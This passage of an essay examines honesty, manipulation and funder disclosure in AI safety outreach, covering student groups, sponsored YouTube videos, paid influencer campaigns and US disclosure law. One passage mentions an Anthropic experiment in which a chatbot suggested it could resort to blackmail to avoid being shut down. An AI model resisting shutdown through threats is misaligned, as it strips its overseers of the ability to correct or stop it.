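# Codes and norms for honest, non-manipulative AI safety outreach

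## Who does AI safety outreach, and why rules were proposed for it

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Outreach is any effort to interest outsiders in the field, from a campus stall to a paid video. An organizer runs a student group, course, retreat or campaign for that purpose. Since the late 2010s, organizers, funders, former members of the field and outside critics have urged people who do outreach to follow rules of honesty and restraint. Most of these rules are non-binding advice.

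### The channels and who pays for them

Students usually enter AI safety through an introductory course, a reading and discussion programme of several weeks that campus groups often call a fellowship. Many groups run a version of AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work). The 2022 guide *AI safety university groups* describes a format in which four to six participants and a facilitator meet for an hour and a half each week, after two and a half hours of reading and exercises. The topics run from the basics of machine learning through existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, to careers in the field. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, one group estimated that over 90% of its organizers and engaged members had taken the course, but that under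 20% of those who took it became engaged members.

Alongside the course, groups hold dinners, guest talks, retreats and one-to-one conversations. Kairos, an organization that funds and mentors student organizers, planned six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. Its staff think short in-person workshops are the best way they know to get people who have already encountered AI safety to work on it full-time.

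Videos and campaigns reach far more people. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), all the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, has funded 30 content projects. Team Human's 2026 petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for an international slowdown and advertises the backing of creators with more than 300 million subscribers.

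Philanthropists pay for much of this outreach. On campuses, a large share of the money has come from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records a $1.17 million grant to support the student groups at Harvard and MIT. In 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $50 million to Kairos over two years.

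### How the groups separated from effective altruism

Many AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that aims to do the most good with given resources. Most of the university groups that the 2022 guide listed as having significant AI safety activities were EA clubs.

The 2023 post *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, by an organizer who had worked with groups at Stanford, Harvard and MIT, gives largely practical reasons for separating. At MIT, AI safety programmes attracted about five times as many applications as EA programmes with similar outreach. EA's reputation had suffered from several scandals, including the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major EA donor. The organizer also thought that spending on salaries, large venues and rented offices would look more acceptable if it was not done in the name of altruism, even if the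 group's motives resembled those of an EA group. This last reason is awkward for anyone who cares about candour, because the new name would help the group avoid a question that its spending might fairly raise. The organizer conceded that AI safety groups had put less emphasis on truth-seeking than the organizer would have liked.

The separation has gone further in names and organizations than in people and money. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in a publication that covers AI, describes the two movements as deeply entangled, with donors and conference speakers in common. The main dates are these:

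- **Late 2010s.** *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, written during a fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, argued that EA members should be more honest than common morality asks.
- **January 2021.** Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, created the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum.
- **2022.** The guide's count of active university groups rose from 16 to about 30 by November, the month FTX collapsed. The essay "Bad Omens in Current Community Building" criticised how EA student groups recruited.
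- **April 2024.** CEA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, sought a co-founder for a separate organization to support AI safety groups, which it described as "not inherently linked to EA".
- **October 2024.** Agustín Covarrubias and a co-author published *AI Safety University Organizing*, which drew on the views of organizers from thirteen groups. Later that month Covarrubias and Topaz (2024), in *Introducing Kairos*, launched the new organization.
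- **July 2025.** Open Philanthropy handed most of its funding of university AI safety groups to Kairos.
- **February 2026.** The Future of Life Institute began an advertising campaign for AI regulation, starting in five US states, on which it could spend up to $8 million, as Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced.
- **July 2026.** *Help us launch AI safety university groups* counted groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities and began a search for students to found more.

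### Persuasion and manipulation

Nearly every proposed rule is meant to ensure that outreach persuades people rather than manipulates them. Persuasion here means giving people reasons they can assess, while manipulation means influencing them by trickery, by pressure or by bypassing their reasoning. Coercion goes further, leaving people no reasonable choice but to comply.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. When reasons fail to persuade her, he might exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, or play up something she fears. Most people would call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common, and there are three competing accounts.

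On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the pure case, if it worked as people imagine. Read strictly, this account excludes everything Irving does, because Tonya still deliberates. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition covers many more cases, but it leaves out guilt trips and nagging from a friend, which are hardly hidden. Counting all non-rational influence as manipulation would mean condemning graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a suit to an interview.

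The trickery account defines manipulation more broadly than deception, as getting someone to adopt a faulty state of mind. That state may be a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention fixed on something that matters little to the choice, so a person can trick someone with true statements. Defenders of this view disagree about whether the manipulator's own beliefs or the facts determine what counts as faulty. For example, an organizer who sincerely expects extinction within a few years might frighten a student accordingly. This is not trickery by the standard of the organizer's beliefs, but it may be by the standard of the facts if the fear turns out to be excessive, and a rule that requires only sincerity would then miss it.

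The pressure account covers nagging and peer pressure, which need not involve any trick. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse, but decides based on the doctor's feelings when the decision should rest on reasons for or against the drug. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among others, and several define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition leaves open what the two have in common. That is a real gap in a theory, but it is tolerable in a set of rules, which can forbid both without explaining how they are related.

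### A campus example

The hard cases in AI safety outreach involve ordinary methods rather than scandalous ones. An example is the Harvard AI Safety Team, which students started in 2022. One of its founders described its methods openly in *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*.

The group focused its website and meetings on research, with little general discussion of existential risk, partly because the founders thought a research framing would attract members. If a student joined for the technical puzzles and learned only later that the organizers hoped to steer members into careers preventing catastrophe, the trickery account would apply. The rule meant to address this is that groups should say what they believe and want. The worry is weaker here because the group admitted only people who were already considering a career in the field.

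Pressure starts with the invitations. The founders wrote individually to people they knew were interested and followed up with each of them, and nearly all joined. Before most meetings, the founder contacted most members, especially those who seemed likely to stay away, and asked them to report absences. A friend might do the same, but a first-year student might find it hard to refuse. Rules that limit repeated contact and protect people's freedom to decline or leave are meant for such students.

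The founder also chose the dinners, good slides and fancy room so that the meetings would feel well run and legitimate, and none of that is evidence about AI. But members also spent about half of each meeting reading in silence, which is about as direct a way as a club has to give people reasons. The readings listed in the announcement come from researchers inside the field, so a rule that asks organizers to help people judge for themselves would have them add readings by a good critic.

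### Where a rule gets its force

Here, a norm is a rule of behaviour that people urge or expect, whether or not anyone has adopted it in writing. A code is a written set of rules that an organization has adopted and that specifies who must follow it. Much confusion about what AI safety groups "must" do comes from mixing up the two, so it helps to ask who issued a rule and what happens to someone who ignores it.

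*The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, a forum post, recommends that people sign a personal commitment to honesty and suggests that the community introduce an honor code. Neither proposal is binding, and readers have to check the evidence themselves. The post supports the signed commitment with a study by Lisa Shu and colleagues, which its journal retracted in 2021 after outside researchers found signs of fabricated data.

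Training reaches organizers more directly. For two semesters before Kairos existed, CEA paired AI safety organizers with experienced mentors. A mentor can teach a norm along with the reason for it and notice when an organizer stops following it, though an organizer who disagrees can still ignore the mentor.

Funders of AI safety outreach can set conditions on the work they support. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who already make videos, required participants to devote 60% of their content during the programme to AI's effects on society. This condition concerned subject matter, not honesty.

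Laws apply even to people who never agreed to them. In 2025, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a right against manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, but it remains a proposal. Most of what worries critics of student groups, such as vague posters or too many invitations, is also too minor to take to court.

### Urgency, and why a norm may still be worth keeping

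People who believe that catastrophe may be a few years away have a particular reason to be less careful about honesty. Every recruit and every month seems to matter a great deal, and a slightly misleading poster seems trivial compared with extinction. This belief already affects what organizers do. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises them to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. Kairos reports that more people are making risky moves into the field, including dropping out of university, and attributes this mainly to a stronger sense of urgency.

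The prospect of a larger audience also tempts people to emphasize frightening details. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley about a video that did poorly at first. It covered an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title had a basis in the paper, so it was not a plain lie, but it focused attention on the most frightening detail available.

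The main argument for resisting such temptations compares trust to a clean water supply. One person who dumps a little rubbish in the water saves some trouble and does almost no damage, but if everyone does it, the water becomes undrinkable. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* describes trust as the same kind of common good. Someone who breaks a norm of honesty uses up a little of that trust and risks their own reputation, and if they belong to a recognisable community, everyone else in it suffers too. The person who breaks the norm sees the gain, while most of the harm falls on others, so even well-meaning people will tend to underestimate the harm.

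The article's example is GiveWell, a charity evaluator with ties to EA. Its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, promoted it on blogs and email forums without revealing their connection to it. When others found out, GiveWell published a full disclosure and apology and wrote to all its donors, but the episode still hurt its reputation.

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Transformer, the man police arrested had posted 34 messages in the public chat of the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack, but industry figures blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" in general. Although this case involved violence, a reputation for dishonesty could spread across the field in the same way.

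The water argument alone does not answer an organizer who believes that some deceptions will never come to light and that high enough stakes justify even a damaged reputation. The article allows that honesty sometimes has serious drawbacks, and claims only that its long-term benefits outweigh them more often than people tend to think. Its better reply is that deception spreads the organizer's mistakes. An organizer who misleads a hundred people into a cause and turns out to be wrong has multiplied the mistake by a hundred, without giving each of them the chance to catch it that open reasoning would have provided. This holds even if nobody ever discovers the deception. It applies most strongly to people who feel certain, because, as the article notes, people who are 90% confident turn out to be right less than half the time.

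## Saying who pays

GiveWell's founders got into trouble for praising the organization without revealing that they ran it. Outreach usually raises a milder form of the same problem, in which the audience doesn't know who is paying for the food, the video or the advertisement. Funder disclosure is the rule that people who do outreach should tell their audience where the money comes from. Hardly anyone objects to this in principle, but people disagree about whom to tell, when, and how far up the chain of grants to trace the money.

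Outreach groups should disclose their funding to the people they are trying to influence. A foundation may list a grant in a public database, but a first-year student at a club stall has no reason to look there. The student also needs to know before handing over an email address, signing a petition or deciding to trust a speaker.

Chains of grants are harder to disclose. Coefficient Giving funds Kairos, which funds student organizers, but neither name would mean much to most students. One step further up the chain is Dustin Moskovitz, whose name they can look up. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists Moskovitz among the early investors in Anthropic, and super PACs that oppose AI regulation accuse safety groups of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized its safety practices, told the newspaper that safety advocates are not raising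 the alarm to help AI labs, though he sees a real risk that many of them are too cozy with the companies. Students may want to know about this dispute even if they can't settle it. Disclosure can reasonably stop at the first person or organization that chose the cause and could end the work by withdrawing the money.

### A student group with a paid organizer

Students tend to assume that a club's organizer is an unpaid fellow student. If a funder pays the organizer, students who assume this will misread a friendly invitation to coffee. Most people who take such jobs cared about the subject first, so a salary does not make them insincere, but it does give them a reason to want the group to grow, especially if renewal of the grant depends on attendance. The organizer's pay is therefore more important to disclose than the pizza budget.

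One funder may also pay an organizer's personal stipend while another funder, or the university, covers the group's expenses. An organizer who says "the student union funds us" would then mislead newcomers about who pays the organizer, even if the statement is true of the group. The rule has to cover both sources of money, and it has to apply wherever a newcomer first meets the group, whether at a stall, on a sign-up form, or in a private message from the organizer.

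A long list of funders can also leave listeners unsure which one matters. A group with six small grants does better to name the largest and keep the full list on its website.

### A sponsored video

On 5 September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist who reviews scientific claims on YouTube, released a video about an offer of money to present AI as a threat to human existence. *Somebody Paid For That Opinion* (Avis, 2026) retells her account, in which the organization had already written her lines and chosen the sources she would cite, and she turned it down. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives a harsher version, in which a lobbying organization would not reveal its funder and its instructions covered even how frightened she should look on camera. *Everybody Who Isn’t ”Viewers Like You* (4 gravitons, 2026), a physics blogger's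 post, links the approach to philanthropists from effective altruism. None of the three names the organization, so it would be unfair to hold the offer against any particular safety group.

If the lobbying organization did hide its funder, Hossenfelder could not have told her viewers who was paying, even if she had taken the money and wanted to be honest about it. Creators can disclose the original funder only if everyone who passes the money along does so too. A creator who cannot find out where the money comes from has a good reason to refuse it.

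The physics blogger thinks the pitch would have been reasonable for somebody else. Public television in the United States has long run on grants from government departments, foundations and companies that want children to learn about particular subjects, and the programmes name those funders on air. Viewers accept this because the presenters are teaching settled material. A journalist could not take money on those terms, since readers want the journalist's own judgement. Some YouTubers are teachers, while others, like Hossenfelder, attract viewers who want to know what they personally think of an idea, and it is not always easy to tell the two kinds apart.

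This distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit AI risk well, because the chance that AI will cause human extinction is disputed, unlike the alphabet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in academia and industry say there is no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. A sponsored explainer on how language models work might pass as teaching, but viewers of one on whether these models will kill everyone would be relying on the presenter's judgement about a disputed question.

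Viewers could easily get that judgement wrong about Hank Green, whose channel SciShow made the episode that ControlAI sponsored. Green told the newspaper that he wants to expose viewers to a variety of views. He pointed to his unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. He added that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who took the episode as a sign that Green shared ControlAI's fears would have been mistaken, and knowing who sponsored it could prevent that mistake.

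The Future of Life Institute, which funds such videos, requires every successful applicant for its creator grants to disclose the institute's support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", according to the programme's page, *Digital Media Accelerator*. This wording is vague about how to disclose, so a creator could apparently comply with a spoken sentence at the start or with a line at the bottom of a description that few viewers open.

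The rule also covers only the fact of support. In September 2026 the institute told applicants it was prioritising certain topics, including the industry's "race-to-replace" and the possibility of losing control of advanced systems. It especially wants creators who will work AI safety into their regular output. Such preferences are normal for a grant programme, but viewers who hear only that the institute "supports" a channel will not learn about them. A sentence saying who chose the topic and whether the funder could change the script would inform viewers better. If Avis is right about what Hossenfelder was offered, the finished script was far more objectionable than the fee.

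ControlAI does not appear to publish an equivalent rule, although its contracts may contain one. *Superintelligent AI*, its front page, openly states the organization's aim of banning the development of superintelligence, so a viewer who learns the sponsor's name can find out its aim in a few seconds.

Support for a creator is harder to label than support for a single video. Individual videos made during the Frame Fellowship may not have had sponsors, but the programme's quota for AI content affected each creator's whole output, and that influence may continue after the funding ends. A disclosure in the creator's profile would cover this better than a label on one post.

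Sponsorship labels can also be lost when videos are cut into clips. 虎嗅网 describes a job advertisement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, posted in June 2026. The job, advertised at $120,000 to $160,000 a year, involved building an "amplifier network" of creators and of people who cut long videos into short clips. If a creator names the sponsor in the first minute and someone else circulates forty seconds from the middle, the clip's viewers won't learn who the sponsor is. A careful funder would ask for an on-screen credit that stays visible during the sponsored part.

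### A public advertising campaign

The Future of Life Institute put its name on its 2026 advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human". In its press release, the institute identified itself as the organizer and gave the maximum budget, and Combs (2026) reported both facts the same day in *'Protect what's human'*. The campaign's sign-up page, Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human*, is on the institute's website. This is about as good as disclosure of a direct funder gets in advertising, but the release describes the institute's age and staff and does not name its donors.

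The recruitment of creators is more troubling. According to 虎嗅网, a public relations firm called People First ran a page seeking construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians, veterans and ordinary hard-working families to post for the campaign. The page repeated the words "hard work", "family", "faith" and "freedom". Creators did not need a minimum number of followers. They would submit material within a common framework, revise it, post it, and be paid in 10 to 15 working days.

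The procedure matches what the firm offers other clients. On *Share Your Support for Core American Values*, a recruitment page for an unrelated campaign, People First invites people with any number of followers to find paid work, "follow the campaign direction" and submit a draft. In its advice to creators, *DOs and DONTs*, the firm takes pride in using everyday social media users to bring "authenticity and relatability" back to marketing, and says many of them have never worked with a brand or organization before.

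A carpenter's post about AI and jobs persuades people because it seems to express the carpenter's own view. If viewers learn that a campaign paid for the post and directed it, much of that effect disappears. Everyone involved in a paid post by an ordinary person therefore has a reason to play down the disclosure, which is not the case with a television advertisement. The carpenter may well believe every word, as Hossenfelder's hypothetical replacement might, but viewers cannot tell whether that is so.

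The institute's rhetoric makes this worse. In announcing the campaign, Hardin complained that the 2026 election debate was missing the perspective of everyday Americans and promised to spotlight their stories. Paying everyday Americans to follow a brief is an odd way to supply that perspective, though it would be defensible if each post plainly said who paid for it. People First may require this, and its use of "paid partnership" suggests that it does not consider the arrangement secret. But the institute's published disclosure rule is for its grant programme and does not clearly bind a contractor's recruits.

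虎嗅网 also objects to the campaign's use of Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide and is quoted in the launch announcement. The article accepts that her grief is genuine but argues that a large advertising budget gives it extra political weight. The same is true of any testimony a campaign publicizes. Garcia spoke under her own name, about her own case, in a document that identified the organization publishing it. This gave readers what they needed to judge her statement, which is all that funder disclosure can reasonably be expected to do.

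### The investigation of pro-industry influencers

Supporters of the AI industry pay creators too. Citing WIRED, 虎嗅网 reports that the advocacy group Build American AI offered TikTok creators with mid-sized audiences $5,000 a video to read a script about how safety regulation would make the United States lose its technological lead. Leading the Future, a super PAC that claimed over $140 million in donations and pledges, was behind the group. The super PAC's backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but OpenAI said that the company itself had given no money and had no organizational tie. Splitting the money among executives, a political committee, an advocacy group and a marketing firm lets each truthfully deny responsibility for the others. A disclosure that names only the direct payer can therefore be accurate but of little use.

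The most detailed evidence on hidden payments comes from Philip Dowdell's investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which Model Republic published on 16 November 2026. The site links to the accounts of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies, so it has a side in the dispute. Dowdell concluded that over 80 influencers on X were "likely" paid to promote a series of mostly pro-industry articles over more than a year. He attributed at least two dozen AI-related campaigns to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship. Urban Legend declined to comment.

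Dowdell examined the links in these posts. An ordinary shortened link goes straight to an article, but these first passed, almost instantly, through the address mycreator.studio, which carried a code for the creator and the campaign. He found more than 8,000 posts that used the address, most of them unrelated to AI.

He relied on two pieces of evidence to connect that address to Urban Legend. First, links to another web domain, which WIRED identified as Urban Legend's in 2022, were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. Second, many of the newer links led to web addresses tagged with "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and any address tagged with a different source was tagged with "urban_legend" too.

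The evidence of payment is less direct. Urban Legend promised creators fees for "conversions" in its terms, which appear in an archived copy of its web application's code dated December 2023. Conversions are clicks, sign-ups or donations that the company can trace to a creator's link. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred such links also invited followers to become paid influencers through a referral link to the company.

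Model Republic makes a strong case that Urban Legend tracked the posts. The creators probably expected money, since they used personal tracking links from a company that pays by the click, although the company's terms are older than the AI campaigns and may have changed. It is much less certain who the clients were. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, for example by defending its chip sales to China, but an industry ally or an investor could have had the same reasons to pay. Urban Legend also works for clients with conflicting aims, and three of the promoted AI articles took a cautionary or pro-safety line. The thousands of redirects did not firmly identify any client. The only firm identification came from a post that was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

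Some of the articles may have been advertisements as well. The website Trending Politics filed four of the five pieces it contributed to these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells editorial advertisements, ran an unsigned piece praising chip sales to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours. So a reader could go from an unlabelled post to a paid article without learning that either was paid for.

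Comparing safety funders' written promises with industry funders' traced behaviour is not a fair test of which side discloses. The Future of Life Institute has a better published rule than anything visible in the Urban Legend posts. But Dowdell's method finds only campaigns that leave a particular kind of trail, and a safety group that paid a creator by bank transfer for an unlabelled video would not leave one.

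### What US law requires

Two bodies of US law look as though they should cover all this, but paid advocacy of ideas falls largely between them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, expects people who endorse a product to clearly and conspicuously disclose any connection with the seller, such as payment, that could affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. They don't have to disclose a connection the audience would already expect. Terms.Law's *Sponsorships, Affiliates & AI* (2025), a guide on a legal website, approves of saying "This video is sponsored by X" early and showing it on screen, but treats a small logo or "Special thanks to X" at the end as risky. Using a platform's disclosure button does not protect a creator whose actual disclosure is hard to find or understand.

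The FTC's endorsement rules cover the promotion of products, which the FTC defines broadly enough to include a company or an industry, so a paid post praising Nvidia could fall under them. A paid post claiming that AI may end humanity sells nothing, unless it also promotes a book or a paid course. The FTC also has limited authority over true nonprofits, and political speech has strong constitutional protection. It is unclear whether the rules require disclosure when a nonprofit hires a commercial agency to pay creators for an opinion.

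Federal election law generally lets a sponsor that is not a political committee run an advertisement calling for AI regulation without stating who paid for it, as long as the advertisement mentions no candidate. The Federal Election Commission requires that statement on advertisements by political committees, and on anyone else's paid public advertisements that urge voters to elect or defeat a federal candidate or that ask for campaign contributions. It also requires the statement on broadcast advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election. Super PACs must also report their donors, while advocacy nonprofits usually don't have to name theirs publicly.

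Broadcasting is the main exception, because federal law requires radio and television stations to identify the sponsor of paid material on any subject. A "Protect What's Human" spot on a North Carolina television station must therefore name its sponsor, even though viewers already know that it is an advertisement. Federal law may not require the same disclosure for a paid post with identical wording on a local teacher's account.

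Platform rules fill part of the gap. Under YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels*, creators must declare sponsorships, endorsements and other commercial relationships, and a label then appears at the start of the video. A fee from ControlAI would naturally count as sponsorship, though a general grant to a channel is less clear. In September 2026, YouTube announced that it would label deals that creators had not declared, according to PPC Land's *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose*. YouTube still has to find those deals, and even in ordinary product marketing, most videos with affiliate links fall short of the FTC's standard. An honest outreach group will therefore have to promise more than the law requires.

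### Naming the funder at first contact

Critics who want organizers to disclose their funding at first contact point out that a student can easily walk away from a stall. By the fourth week of a course, the student has made friends and spent ten hours on the reading, and these critics worry that learning then who pays the organizer will feel more embarrassing than informative.

Hossenfelder's experience gives another reason to name funders. Her main point, according to Avis, was that when she declines the offer, it goes to the next person until somebody accepts. Viewers never see the refusals. If five channels warn of catastrophe within a month, viewers may take the warnings for five independent judgements when one funder has paid for all of them. They can correct this mistake only if every channel names its funder.

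The standard reply is that a funder's identity does not refute an argument. An organizer's good reason for thinking that AI systems will be hard to control is equally good whether Moskovitz, a student union or nobody paid for the room. People on every side can also be suspected of bias, since a researcher who warns of extinction may depend on donors who fear it, and a company founder who dismisses the danger may depend on investors who do not. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. An organizer might reasonably fear that students who hear about a rich donor will repeat a phrase like that instead of thinking about the argument.

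The reply is right about arguments that the listener can check, but most newcomers to AI safety cannot check much at first. They rely on the speaker to choose the readings, describe expert opinion fairly and mention the best objections, so they need to know what might affect the speaker's choices, including funding. Funding deserves more attention when the audience is relying on someone's judgement, as Hossenfelder's viewers do, than when the speaker is working through a proof on a whiteboard. The reply is therefore a good reason not to dismiss a paid speaker, but it does not justify keeping the payment quiet.

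Disclosure can be brief, which addresses the practical complaint that people at a pizza event don't want a lecture on philanthropy. For example, the Philadelphia Inquirer's article on AI influencers quotes an OpenAI executive's view and then notes, in a single parenthesis, that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Readers learn this where it matters, with little interruption.

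A student group could manage something similar in two sentences. Suppose that Kairos pays an organizer called Maya. At the stall and on the sign-up form, the group might use this:

> The nonprofit Kairos pays Maya to run this group and pays for our food. Kairos gets money from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

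Maya can say this aloud in about fifteen seconds. A stranger who hears it learns that she is doing a job, which "supported by Kairos" in a website footer would not make clear. It also traces the funding far enough back to include a name the stranger can look up. A funder could easily check whether the group was using it.

The last clause is the most likely to cause trouble, because some students will wrongly conclude that the group works for Anthropic. Maya can correct that when it comes up. If an organizer cut the reference to prevent the misunderstanding, a student who later learned of the investment from a hostile source would reasonably wonder why the group had named the donor but left out the investment.

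The statement is weaker on incentives because it leaves out whether Maya's pay depends on how many people join and whether Kairos has any say over the readings. If either is true, the group should disclose that instead of mentioning the food.

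## Saying what the group believes and wants

A student who knows that Kairos pays Maya still doesn't know what her group is for, how dangerous she thinks AI is, or what she wants the student to do about it. Critics who accuse a group of hiding its agenda may mean any of these, and the distinction matters because different people are responsible for disclosing them. The group should state its purpose wherever it advertises. Maya should be honest about her own beliefs whenever she talks about the risk. If she hopes that a particular student will change degree or apply for a job, she should say so before that hope affects how she treats the student.

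### Being open about one thing and not another

Suppose the group writes on its poster that it works to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. That is a clear and honest statement of its purpose. But if Maya thinks there is a one in three chance of human extinction and tells visitors to the stall that it is a remote possibility worth insuring against, she is still misleading them about her beliefs.

She could also do the reverse, telling anyone who asks over coffee that she expects disaster while the group advertises itself as a machine learning reading club. Students who never ask her will not find out what they have joined. Or she might be frank about the group and her fears, but invite a student to dinner because she sees him as a future full-time researcher, without telling him that is the reason.

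Maya might also openly urge students to take a certain course and apply to a certain organization while privately doubting that either does much good. A member of the EA community raised this worry on its forum after noticing that some organizers thought extinction from AI was a very big problem but considered it too weird to say so. These organizers introduced new members to global health and animal welfare first, and when they got to AI, they talked about people misusing it before mentioning anything stranger. The commenter would not have objected if this order had reflected what the organizers believed, but feared that even after AI became easier to bring up, the organizers would keep playing "persuasion games" about something else, such as how sure they were of the remedies.

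Another organizer replied that most students at a club fair want only a sentence or two. Describing EA as a search for the best careers and charities makes students think of poverty, while leading with AI gives the wrong description of the many members who care mostly about other things. This is a fair defence for an EA club but a weak one for an AI safety group, which has only one subject to mention. The same organizer thought that "there's a decent chance AI could kill us all" conveys a similar idea to saying that society takes AI's risks too lightly. I doubt many listeners would agree, since someone worried only about deepfakes could say the second.

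Hopes are the hardest of the three to state, partly because organizers may not have settled what they hope for. *the soul of ea is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, discusses the claim that EA groups became more honest when they turned openly to AI, because career changes into AI had always been their main measure of success, and calls it question-begging. Arguably the groups had wanted people to do the most good, all things considered, so how each person reached an answer mattered. In that case, a group that now announces "we want you to work on AI safety" would be adopting a new hope rather than admitting to one it already had. Organizers can check what their group hopes for by looking at what it counts. If it reports to its funder how many members moved into AI safety jobs, it should tell newcomers that it hopes they will do the same, whatever its mission statement says about open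 inquiry.

### What organizers voted for

Organizers gave their own view of these duties in one small poll. In August 2024, about 15 of them joined a structured discussion at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups. They voted for or against each of 21 claims, and voted separately on whether they wanted to discuss it. Covarrubias and a co-author had drawn up the claims for their guide, *AI Safety University Organizing*, based mainly on written retrospectives from groups at seven universities.

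Nine organizers agreed that advertising should explicitly mention extinction or other catastrophic concerns, and 0.5 disagreed. Only 3.5 agreed that organizers should be "as truthful as possible in your outreach, including being ~doomy" (slang for expecting catastrophe), and 8 disagreed. The half votes presumably came from people who were torn. The votes total 9.5 on the first claim and 11.5 on the second, so several of those present did not vote on one or both.

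It would be unfair to report this as a vote against truthfulness, because the second claim combines several ideas. Being as truthful "as possible" might mean telling every passer-by all of one's private fears, which hardly anyone does on any subject. "Doomy" might describe a gloomy manner that an organizer could avoid while giving the same facts. The wording also presupposes that the truth is doomy, so an organizer who puts the risk at 2% could have voted no because they thought it inaccurate. The numbers don't distinguish these people from someone who expects extinction and would rather students didn't know. The vote was also taken at a workshop, so it doesn't show what anyone says at a stall.

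Nearly everyone who voted was willing to name the subject, but most would not endorse full candour when it was combined with alarm. That is compatible with a common practice in which the group states its purpose in measured terms and the organizers keep their own estimates to themselves. The guide's summary is also consistent with this practice. Organizers thought it important to be upfront about catastrophic risk, but they saw a lot of latitude in the wording and gave "existential risks", "global catastrophic risks" and "risks from advanced AI" as options. The last of these could also describe the subject of a club about biased hiring software. A group that used it on a poster with no further explanation would technically follow a norm that almost all the voters supported, but would tell students very little.

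Eight people wanted to discuss the claim about truthfulness, more than wanted to discuss any other claim except one. Yet the guide lists naming catastrophic risk among the lessons stated with most confidence and includes no lesson about truthfulness. A better poll would ask separately whether organizers should give their own estimate when a student asks, whether they should volunteer it at first contact, and whether they may soften language that matches what they believe. I expect nearly all organizers would say yes to the first question. They would probably disagree more about the other two.

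In a comment under the guide, an organizer who had recently helped start a group at the University of Buenos Aires described using the gradual approach. The group did not emphasize catastrophic risks much at first. It presented its course as an exploration of AI's risks and its transformative effects on society, and the readings gradually introduced the heavier topics. One regular, a physics professor, had come to learn about reducing bias in her research and discovered that AI safety was much bigger than she expected.

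The professor kept coming, so she may well have been glad about what she discovered. Whether the group treated her properly depends on what the organizers thought the course was for. If they saw it as a survey of AI's effects on society, with catastrophe as one topic, they described it accurately. If they had founded the group because they were worried about catastrophe, they let her take weeks to learn something they could have put on the sign-up form. The organizer also wished the group had made a page with full details and answers to common questions earlier, and a sentence there about that worry would have been enough. Starting a course with easier material is ordinary teaching, and is a problem only if the students don't know where the course is going.

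### Whether silence can be a lie

In 2023, AI companies began publishing responsible scaling policies, promises to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Many people in AI safety praised these policies in public, though some of them privately thought that a sane world would have stopped building towards AGI altogether. In the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour (signing as "Gabe") accused those people of lying.

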